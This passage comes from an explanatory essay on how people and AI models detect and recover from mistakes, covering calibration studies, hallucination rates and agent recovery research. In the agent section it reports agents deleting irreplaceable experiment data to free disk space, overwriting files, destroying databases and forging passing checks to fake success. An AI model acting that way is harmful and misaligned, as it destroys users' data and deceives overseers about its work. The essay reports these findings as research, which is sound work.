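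The worst failure to adjust was Gemini's on the sketches. It recognised fewer than one in 20 and then estimated that it had recognised 14, four more than it had forecast. ChatGPT's and Gemini's estimates after the task were never reliably better than their forecasts and were mostly worse. People became better at judging their score on the sketches and perhaps slightly better on the university questions, where the change was small enough to be chance. They did not improve on the trivia, where their final estimate was 9.7 right answers out of 22, fewer than the 11 expected from tossing a coin.

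Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a news item about the research, reports that only the people appeared able to adjust. The table doesn't fully support this, because Claude 3.5 Haiku improved on both its quizzes. Its improvements were small, though, and repeated runs of one chatbot vary much less than 110 people do, so a small change can more easily reach statistical significance. The two Claude models also had smaller misses than people on both quizzes, before and after. In these studies, people had a modest advantage in learning from the task.

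Cash and colleagues suggest that people can draw on the experience of answering, such as struggling to remember something, to judge how sure they are, and that chatbots presumably can't. Stewart and colleagues found that a similar cue, how easily an answer comes to mind, underlies the feeling of being right. The experience of answering helps with sketches, because people know when they can't make out a drawing. It helps less with facts that nobody would know offhand.

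People were overconfident too. On the university questions, they predicted they would get 18 out of 30 right but got 15.5, when random guessing would have given about 15.

Cash and colleagues measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the sketches, people scored 0.79, ChatGPT 0.76 and Gemini 0.74. Gemini is thus an extreme version of Ben, since it ranked its guesses about as well as people did but overestimated how many it got right by more than 13. Its 0.74 is a rough estimate because it had so few right answers.

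On the trivia, people scored 0.50, so their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.65, Gemini 0.62, ChatGPT 0.57 and Haiku 0.48. On the university questions, people and all four models scored between 0.52 and 0.58. These figures pool all the answers, which is a little unfair to people, since a cautious person's 70% may mean the same as a bold person's 90%. When each person was scored separately, the averages were 0.55 and 0.57 on the two quizzes. Even so, people could barely tell which of these answers were wrong, although they usually know when they have pressed a wrong key.

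### Confidence in words and in numbers

The chatbots in these studies stated their confidence in words or percentages. On clinical questions, older models stated nearly the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, the confidence of 12 models averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Weaker models tended to be more confident. GPT-3.5 was right 49% of the time with an average confidence of 82%, while GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 63%.

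A model's confidence can also be measured from the probabilities it gives to the candidates for its next word, which on a multiple-choice question include the possible answers. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared these probabilities with the models' stated confidence on 2,487 questions. Stated confidence was typically 90 to 100 out of 100, whether or not the answer was right. But in every model, the probability of the chosen answer was more likely to exceed 80% when the answer was right. When it was wrong, the model had often spread its probabilities over several options.

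These models had an internal signal of confidence, but their statements barely reflected it. This is evidence against the view of Quattrociocchi and colleagues that a model has no such signal behind the phrase "I'm not sure". The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests that training may cause this mismatch, because people who rate models' answers tend to prefer the ones that sound confident.

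Steyvers and Peters regard stated confidence as the true test of a model's metacognition, because an outside observer infers the uncertainty when it comes from the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. Those probabilities can be just as useful for recovering from errors if something acts on them. For example, a program can request a second attempt when a model spreads its probabilities over several answers, but a person reading the reply in a chat window sees only the words.

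### Guessing or admitting ignorance

A model can also act on its uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

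The rate covers only questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all.

The rate varies widely among leading models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

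The rate is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are wrong. The published scores imply that Opus 5.5 got about 65 questions in 100 right and 17 wrong, so about a fifth of the answers it gave were wrong. Carbon got 58 right and about five wrong, and Argon 48 right and about two wrong. Because Opus 5.5 gave the most right answers and the most wrong ones, it might suit someone who can easily check the answers, but someone who can't would be safer with Carbon or Argon.

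A model could get a rate of zero by refusing every question, so a low rate is impressive only if accuracy is also good. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on an earlier version of the test, Argon was right 50% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Argon may have known fewer of the answers or withheld some correct ones, and these scores can't distinguish between the two. Argon's rate was 15% on that version and 4% on the current one, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so rates are comparable only within a version.

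These rates can also change quickly within one company. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. On the current version, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

This much variation rules out any general claim that machines can or can't tell when they don't know something. All of these systems are large language models, so that alone can't explain why one guesses on 4% of its failures and another on 59%. The most likely cause is how each company trains its models, which a company can change. Cash and colleagues' quizzes asked for an answer to every question, so they provide no human rate for comparison.

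Declining to answer also helps with only one kind of error. A model may have some sign that something is missing when it finds no answer to a factual question, but it may have none when it has misread a problem, like a person who answers "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball problem.

### Explaining a mistake afterwards

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) tested whether models that can explain a mistake well also judge well. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The youngest wrote formally and said he was unsure whether he was happy, while the oldest wrote about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. Six models had to match the answers to the ages and say how sure they were. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right on average.

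| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Like Anna, GPT-5.6 Sol had almost exactly the right average confidence, but across several versions of the task it was no more confident in its right matches than in its wrong ones. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and only slightly (a correlation of 0.12). Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong, so rechecking only their less confident matches would have tended to catch fewer errors than rechecking their more confident ones.

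Lee then told the models the true ages and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. It mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114, for example admitting that it had taken an enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. Yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six models. The finding is that a good explanation of an error is poor evidence of good judgment. Lee does not claim that DeepSeek failed to learn, because each session started afresh and it had no chance to apply an explanation to a later attempt.

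With only three texts, the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how often models misjudge writers in general. Lee also did not give the task to people, who might well have made the same assumptions about formal writing. People, too, give fluent explanations that reveal little about how they chose, as the experiments with swapped photographs showed.

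## AI agents after their first mistake on a long task

The models that matched exam answers to ages started each session afresh, so they could explain a wrong match but never act on the explanation. An agent on a long task can act on its mistakes, because after each step, such as typing a command, it sees the result before choosing the next. It also has more to correct, because a wrong step can change a file or a customer's account, and later steps may build on the change.

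### The first mistake in 2,518 runs

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs by AI agents and marked the step where each first went wrong, if it did. In 1,851 runs the agent worked in a Linux terminal, which they call computer use. In 565 it fixed reported problems in real software, and in 102 it analysed biological data. The software and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. Two annotators marked each run separately, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers released 1,423 runs as a test called TRAVERSE, in which other models must find the first mistake.

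A step counted as a mistake if it met three conditions. The agent had to commit to something, rather than only read a file. The choice had to be wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, not only in hindsight. And it had to lead away from any path that could still solve the task.

About 1,120 runs contained such a mistake. In 30.5% of them the agent solved the task anyway, which the study counts as recovery. In 38.5%, a language model that read the agent's later reasoning found no sign that the agent had noticed anything wrong. Agents that did notice were mostly reacting to an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

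Mistakes also came in clusters. In software, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. One mistake may cause the next, for example when an agent edits several files based on the same false belief. But an agent would also make one mistake after another if the task were too hard for it, and these rates don't show which explanation is right. A language model that classified the mistakes attributed 42% of those in the first third of a run to earlier mistakes, and 61% of those in the last third, which gives some support to the first explanation.

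If the chance of a wrong step depended only on the step before, a string of wrong steps would last an average of 1.7 steps on software tasks and 2.4 on terminal tasks. So agents usually returned to correct steps quickly. But a correct step doesn't necessarily undo the harm done by an earlier mistake. In about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct in itself.

Faulty reasoning and planning accounted for 35% of all mistakes but 46% of first mistakes. Execution errors, such as commands the system rejected, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first ones. Agents, like people, seem to have more trouble with errors of judgment than with errors of execution, probably for a similar reason. A computer rejects a malformed command at once, but it runs a bad plan just as it would a good one.

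### Tests that catch what the agent misses

Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks in which they made a mistake. Terminal agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of such tasks.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback from the environment. Suppose an agent misunderstands what a function returns and edits a program accordingly. When it runs the program's tests, one fails with an error report that identifies a line. The agent rewrites the line and the test passes. It never had to recognise its misunderstanding, because the tests detected the error, helped locate it and confirmed the repair. An agent setting up a server in a terminal may see that something is wrong, but often has no test to show which earlier choice caused the problem or whether a new attempt has fixed it.

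Within either kind of task, noticing the mistake made almost no difference to whether agents recovered. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed, by the same language model's judgment. Terminal agents recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed and 16% when they hadn't. In the pooled data, noticing appears to make recovery less likely, but only because most of the noticing happened in the terminal, where agents seldom recovered.

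The overall recovery rate of 30.5% depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Of the runs with a first mistake, 829 were terminal tasks and 259 were software tasks. With equal numbers of each, the rate would have been about 45%.

In the published counts, a marked mistake also made little difference in software tasks. Runs without one solved the task about 77% of the time, only five points more than runs with one. In terminal tasks the gap was about 32 points, 51% against 19%. Perhaps tests helped agents recover in nearly every software run that went wrong, or perhaps the annotators marked many steps in software runs that did little damage. Mistakes in terminal tasks may also have been harder to fix for reasons unrelated to feedback. Nobody checked this by giving agents the same task with and without tests. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and on the two kinds of task "directional".

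An outside checker can help even when it gives the agent no feedback. A small model, trained on the marked runs to judge whether each step was right, raised success on a set of terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2% by choosing the best of several attempts at each task. Much larger general-purpose models were worse checkers. The best of six found the exact first mistake in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed terminal runs.

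### The deleted experiment

Feedback from the environment covers only what someone has arranged to check. In one run, an agent building a software project got the message "No space left on device". It correctly concluded that it needed to free space, then found and deleted the largest directory. The build then worked, the project passed its check, and the benchmark scored the task as solved. The deleted directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost.

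The agent read the message correctly and chose a reasonable remedy, but it deleted the directory without finding out what was in it. The disk error then disappeared and the check passed. This kind of feedback helps software agents recover from mistakes, but here it made the deletion look correct, because the check covered only the project and not the rest of the disk.

Noticing the mistake a second later would not have helped either, just as the French traffic controller could not call back the train. Safeguards against such errors have to be in place before the action, such as a backup or a rule that the agent needs permission to delete.

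The researchers searched all the runs for similar behaviour and found 65 unsafe actions, including 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions of data and 13 destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent mentioned no risk. A simple keyword search would have missed 77% of them. Annotators had marked more than half of these actions as correct, so the recovery rate leaves out most of this harm. Irreversible damage was rare in solved runs, however, occurring in 3 to 14 of them (about 1% at most), depending on which language model did the judging. Some agents also faked success, for instance by forging a passing check, mostly on open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic check to catch this.

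Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, examined 30 runs in simulated applications, one state at a time, to find when an agent's error becomes impossible to undo. In the nine runs where they could identify the exact moment, it was the wrong action itself, so detecting the error sooner would not have saved those runs. In another 14, the agent could still have undone the error at the end of the run.

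### Taking over after a mistake

Researchers can test recovery directly by restoring the situation just after a mistake and letting an agent continue. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *CUA-Recovery* with long office tasks that spanned several desktop applications. They collected 619 failed runs by six agents and found the decisive mistake in each. They then replayed each run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake and had the same agent take over. The agent received the earlier steps as its own history, with no warning about the mistake, and had up to 100 more steps to finish.

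In one of the original runs, a user asked for his usual order from a salad restaurant. The agent, Kimi K3, failed to open the order history at step 3 and carried on. The mistake became clear only at step 43, when the agent reported the order as complete.

Another model read what each agent wrote after taking over and judged whether it had recognised that something had gone wrong earlier. Agents completed the task in 15.6% of runs where they recognised the error and 12.2% of runs where they didn't. All six agents did better when they recognised the error, but by only 0.4 to 6.3 percentage points. Even the most successful agent completed just 34.7% of the runs in which it recognised an error. Agents often identified a problem and then left the damaged data in place, or repaired only some of the consequences. This fits the terminal results, where noticing an error made a difference of about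 two points.

The success rates are low partly because of how Hu and colleagues built the test. They took every starting point from a run in which the agent had failed to recover. They also used only points up to the moment when the mistake became plain in the original run, so some agents had little on their screens to notice. The mistake typically took 17 steps to show, and in 60% of cases showed only at the last step. Hu and colleagues define their headline completion rate, at most 25.5%, as success in at least one of three tries. But the best agent succeeded in more than 30% of single tries, so the figure probably measures success in all three.

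Dokme and colleagues tested how agents recover from errors with different amounts of help. They started from 129 errors that ten openly available models had made in simulated customer service, applications and phone apps. In one case, an agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the system reported success. Twelve models then continued from each error with no help, with a notice that an earlier action was wrong, with the location of that action, or with a repair plan. To recover fully, an agent had to undo the error, leave protected data intact and finish the task. In tasks with a customer, it also had to follow company policy and admit the error.

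| Help given | Error undone, all models | Full recovery, all models | Error undone, GPT-6.1 Sol | Full recovery, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice of an error | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Location of the error | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

GPT-6.1 Sol was the best of the twelve, though it did not attempt the phone-app tasks.

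Knowing where the error was helped PaLM 2 correct its reasoning, but it barely helped most of these agents. A model can replace a faulty line of reasoning by writing a different one, but an agent has to work out which further actions will reverse the effects of a faulty action, and some effects can't be reversed. The researchers proved that 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix, and they could demonstrate a fix for only 57. Among those 57, excluding the phone-app tasks, the best model with a repair plan recovered fully in 54% of cases.

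An agent can also finish a task without fixing its error. This happened in 40 of the 84 phone-app runs that passed their final check, including some with a duplicate payment. Rahman and colleagues counted any solved task as a recovery, so some of their recoveries may also have left damage. Most models admitted errors even less often. In customer-service runs without a repair plan, GPT-6.1 Sol told the customer about the error 74% of the time, and no other model did so more than 6% of the time.

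Training can improve recovery from such errors. Hu and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 8,577 runs in which an agent had made a real mistake and then finished the task. When the model took over a run containing its own errors, the share it recognised rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. The same amount of training on runs with no mistakes raised it only to 23.6%. The model also completed 24.5% of ordinary tasks started from scratch, up from 9.2%. In the multiplication and Sudoku experiments, by contrast, training on artificial errors barely carried over to natural ones. Even after training on real mistakes, the Qwen model almost never completed a task when it took over one of its own failed runs.

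### Evidence that agents did not use

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that agents that recover poorly from mistakes often have the information they need to recover. In one run from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Two of the results it received had shown that something was wrong.

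They then analysed 95 other failed runs, in most of which several agents had worked together to answer a question. In 68 of them (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run ended. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of those 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one checker noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

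The agents did not fully remove the error in any of the 95 runs. They typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief, and soon ran into the same problem again.

These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't describe agents in general. If an agent uses the evidence to repair its error, the run will probably succeed and be left out of the sample. The absence of successful repairs is therefore almost a consequence of studying only failures. An investigator who studied only air crashes would find the same thing about pilots, which is one reason airlines also send observers on ordinary flights. The study does show that when agents failed, the evidence they needed was usually available.

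The labels are also uncertain because a language model made them and no person has checked a sample. In runs where people had marked the decisive step, the model's choice of where the trouble began was within one step of it 59% of the time. Some failures also weren't caused entirely by the agents. In one set of 58 runs, a content filter shut down the coordinating agent 26 times, and in 25 of those cases the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had given.

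### Counting the small repairs

For *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), annotators recorded every error in 1,259 successful and failed runs, whether or not it threatened the task, and found 1,403 errors. In one run, an agent searching for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake on the next step, and three steps later it had reopened the airline's site to continue.

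Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, using only what they saw on the screen. A typical repair took two or three steps. In about a quarter of repairs, the agent showed no sign of recognizing the error, much as people correct some eye movements without noticing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its desktop errors, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. The gap was about as large on tasks where both models had made errors.

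Agents that repaired all their errors completed 60.0% of their tasks, compared with 20.6% for those that repaired none and 18.0% for those that repaired only some. A single unrepaired error may be enough to spoil a task. Task difficulty could also explain part of this pattern, because in easy tasks errors are probably easier to repair and the rest of the work is easier to finish.

A weaker model can do much worse on a similar measure. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made errors in 84% of its runs with software tools and later repaired 18.7% of its wrong steps.

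The recovery rate depends heavily on what a study counts as a mistake and as a recovery.

| Study | What counted as a mistake | What counted as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Any error along the way | Repairing that error | 55% desktop, 33% web |
| Rahman and colleagues | The first step away from any solution | Solving the task | 72% software, 19% terminal |
| Li and Cai | Any plainly wrong step, by one small model | Repairing that step | 19% |
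| Hu and colleagues | The decisive mistake in a failed run | Completing the task after taking over | 16% if recognised, 12% if not |
| Dokme and colleagues | A mistake with a lasting effect | Undoing it and finishing the task, with no help | 2% on average, 16% for the best model |

The third condition for a mistake in TRAVERSE, that the step leaves no path to a solution, lowers the recovery rate by definition. A mistyped command that the agent corrects on the next step doesn't count, because a solution is still reachable, so the rate excludes the easiest repairs. Read strictly, the condition would make recovery impossible, but 343 runs with a marked mistake still solved the task, so the annotators must have applied it more loosely. The study also excluded 588 failed runs in which the annotators found no single decisive mistake, which raised the rate. If each of these runs had counted as an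 unrepaired mistake, the recovery rate would have been about 20%.

None of these studies gave people the same tasks, and no study appears to have done so. The nearest is *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), which traced errors in experiments that a person and a team of AI agents ran together. A single participant made, caught and fixed the error in only 7–13% of corrections, while at least two took part in 59–68%. The person's errors were mostly slips, misread statuses and poor estimates. Once, the person said that no data had been collected yet, and an agent corrected this from the files on disk. The person caught 12% of the agents' errors in two experiments and 26% in a third, often by judging whether the results made scientific sense, while the agents tended to find faults in code and logs. The person and the agents had different jobs, so these figures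 can't show which recovers better.

Other comparisons with people are even less exact. The 55% for desktop errors is close to the share of wrong system settings that airline crews caught, but pilots have a colleague checking their work, and the tasks have almost nothing in common. People may have recovered where these agents did not, but nobody has tested this.

### Tasks that take people hours

Agents do finish long tasks, which would be unlikely if they recovered this badly from all their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes with 50% success. In January, AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gave Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes of a skilled person's work. According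 to Wang and colleagues, the time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, so newer models can probably manage longer tasks.

A task that takes a skilled person nearly five hours offers many chances to go wrong, so a model that completes it must either make few serious mistakes or repair most of them. The time horizon doesn't distinguish between these. The agents in the software and terminal runs were built on 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and newer models may be better at both avoiding and repairing mistakes. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, the kind of work in which agents recovered most often.

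*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, argues that reliable completion of long tasks in real use lags behind what the models can do. It also notes that researchers dispute whether times measured on benchmark tasks carry over to messier work. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half of its attempts, and any damage from a failed attempt may remain. Successful attempts can also do damage, because a time horizon counts only whether tasks are completed. The agent that deleted the experiment, for example, had completed its task.

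## Whether to compare recovery or accuracy

Agents that finish tasks of several hours are hard to square with a well-known argument about language models. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture from his time as Meta's chief AI scientist, supposed that each token a model writes has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

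(1 − *e*)^*n*,

which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed", and he used the word again at a New York University seminar in September 2025, as PPC Land reported.

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of an agent's task. Wang and colleagues calculate that at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below half at 69 steps. After 100 steps it is 37%, and after 1,000 it is about one in 23,000.

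### Three assumptions

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists its assumptions: the error rate is constant throughout the text, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls an interview in which LeCun conceded to the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence is a strong assumption, and Fridman asked whether the process might correct itself.

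These assumptions matter a lot for current models because their answers are long. DeepSeek's R1 wrote about 7,200 tokens on average before its first answer, and on the 2025 AIME that answer was right 86% of the time. For the formula to give 86% over 7,200 tokens, the model could make a fatal error only once in about 47,000 tokens. The formula can't be used to distinguish whether R1 almost never goes wrong or goes wrong more often and repairs the error before answering.

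In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption of a constant error rate. They argue that only 5–10% of tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, depend on distant parts of the text, and that the model gets the rest almost always right. If each token in a 1,000-token text has a 1% chance of being wrong, the text will practically never be flawless. If only 90 key tokens carry that risk, the chance of a flawless text rises to 40%. But as long as key tokens are a fixed share of the text, that chance still decays exponentially with length, only more slowly. To avoid exponential decay, Arbuzov and colleagues have to assume that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which they present as a hypothesis, not a measurement.

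Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) that a system can avoid the decay on a suitable task. They split a puzzle with 20 disks into more than a million moves, asked for each move several times and chose among the answers by vote. The system finished without a wrong move. Voting works when the errors on a move differ between attempts, so that a wrong answer seldom gets enough votes. It would not help with an error that a model makes every time.

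### A model with repair in it

Wang and colleagues replace LeCun's formula with a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*, because the agent makes a mistake. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability *r*, because the agent repairs the mistake, and fails for good with probability *b*. (Here *r* is a chance per step, whereas the recovery rate of earlier sections was a share of errors.) Write *c*ₙ and *x*ₙ for the probabilities that the run is clean or contaminated after *n* steps. Then

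*c*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *q*)*c*ₙ + *r*·*x*ₙ

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *q*·*c*ₙ + (1 − *r* − *b*)*x*ₙ,

and the run has survived with probability *c*ₙ + *x*ₙ. Take *q* = 0.03, *r* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.05. After one step, 3% of runs are contaminated. In the second step, a tenth of those return to the clean state, a twentieth fail, and 3% of the clean runs become contaminated in their turn.

The table gives the results after 100 steps. Wang and colleagues chose *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05 only as an illustration.

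| Error rate *q* | Repair rate *r* | Failure rate *b* | Survived | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 0.015 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

LeCun's formula gives the 0.05 in the top row, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. An agent that repairs nothing does as badly as he says, but if it repairs a tenth of its outstanding mistakes at each step, it survives four times as often with the same error rate.

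Starting from *r* = 0.1, halving the error rate raises survival from 0.44 to 0.64, and doubling the repair rate raises it to 0.59. The two are largely interchangeable, and the exchange rate is easy to work out. Each mistake eventually ends in repair or in failure, and the chance that it ends in failure is

*b*/(*r* + *b*).

With *r* = 0.1, one third of mistakes are fatal. Halving *q* halves the number of fatal mistakes. To do the same by repair alone, the fatal share must fall to one sixth, which takes *r* = 0.25. The table shows 0.64 for both changes. Halving *b* has nearly the same effect on survival, so an agent also gains from anything that keeps a mistake reversible for longer, such as a backup.

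Real agents fit the model only roughly. After a correct step, the software agents that Rahman and colleagues studied made a wrong one 3.0% of the time, which happens to equal *q* here. Nobody has measured *r* and *b* in the same way, because a correct step after a wrong one doesn't necessarily undo the harm. In the model, *q* also stays the same however often the agent has gone wrong and recovered, whereas a difficult task will produce more mistakes throughout.

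*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data by other researchers, which found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at the same task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This suggests that an agent's failures come largely from tasks it can't do, and less from bad luck along the way.

This makes it hard to infer error repair from the time-horizon curves. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), suggested that METR's results fit a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a person. An agent would then have a half-life, so if it completed half of one-hour tasks, it would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. According to Zhao, Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on, as it might if agents became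 familiar with the task.

Zhao shows that the curves can't support that conclusion. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour on half of all tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The risk of failure seems to fall from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second, even though it is constant on every task. The average falls because the agent has failed most of the hard tasks by the second hour.

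Running each task twice helps to separate the two. In this example, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 41% of the time, as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. If double successes were more common than single successes on tasks twice as long, the risk would be rising during a task. Zhao finds this pattern for five frontier models in METR's first data release. Mistakes could be piling up faster than agents repair them, but Zhao points out that the pattern could also arise because human working time is a loose measure of difficulty. In METR's later release, the result depends on how the researchers obtained the human times.

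### Computers that expect to fail

Computer engineers have argued for measuring recovery since at least 2002. Patterson, Brown and colleagues, in *Recovery Oriented Computing*, treat hardware faults, software bugs and operators' mistakes as "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved". The standard measure of a service is its availability, the share of time that it works:

time to failure / (time to failure + time to repair),

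with both times averaged. A server that fails every 1,000 hours and takes an hour to restore is available 99.9% of the time. It reaches 99.99% if it fails a tenth as often, or if it fails as often as before and comes back in six minutes. Only the ratio matters, so the two improvements are worth exactly the same.

Fox's *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* gives practical reasons to prefer quick repair. First, anyone can time a repair, but hardly any customer could check the 120-year time to failure that manufacturers quoted for their disks. Second, short outages affect users less. In April 2002 eBay was down for 280 minutes, which made the news. A six-minute outage every week would have added up to about as much downtime over the year, but probably nobody would have reported it.

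Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) compare software with buildings in *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*. Civil engineers in California have to design for earthquakes because a collapsed building stays collapsed, whereas failed software can be replaced milliseconds later. The paper's method restarts the smallest part of a program that might be at fault, then progressively larger parts if that doesn't work.

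This carries over to agents only in part. Candea and colleagues point out that internet services handle large numbers of short requests, so a crash loses little work. An agent that crashes during a long task can lose much more. A restart also helps because it returns a program to a state that its engineers know to be good. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have gone wrong again.

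### Recovery as a buffer

The engineers' argument is about reliability, and robustness is a slightly different thing. Melanie Mitchell's complaint about the kiwis was that accuracy drops when a problem changes in a way that shouldn't matter. A simple calculation shows why recovery bears on this. If *r* and *d* are once more the recovery and damage rates, a variation that lowers first-pass accuracy by some amount Δ lowers accuracy after a review by

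Δ(1 − *r* − *d*).

A system that is right 90% of the time and repairs none of its errors has the same final accuracy as one that is right 60% of the time at the first attempt and repairs three quarters of its errors. If the problems change so that each system loses 20 points at the first attempt, and the repair rates stay the same, the first system drops to 70% and the second only to 85%. Their ordinary accuracy scores are identical until the problems change, which is a good argument for measuring recovery as well.

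The buffer works only if the recovery rate holds up when the problem changes, and this is the weakest part of the argument. A variation that makes someone misread a problem will often mislead the check too, as when volunteers applied the wrong rule and then judged their answers by it. The measured recovery rates are also modest. Franiatte and colleagues' volunteers corrected 31% of their wrong answers and spoiled 15% of their right ones, so a 20-point drop in their initial accuracy would lower their final accuracy by about 11 points. Llama 3.1 70B, which corrected 35% and spoiled 5% on reading questions, would lose 12. A high damage rate also shrinks the drop, but only because the reviewer has already spoiled some of the answers that the variation would have made wrong. The tasks were different, so the similarity between these losses means little, but it doesn't support the idea that people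 have a large buffer on reasoning problems and models have none.

Recovery is also not necessary for robustness. A pocket calculator is robust at multiplication even though it never corrects itself. People who rely on a system care how often its final results are wrong, under which conditions, and how bad the wrong results are. Recovery matters because it affects all three. A definition of robustness that left out first-pass accuracy would rank a system that makes and corrects many mistakes above one that makes hardly any.

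### What a recovery rate leaves out

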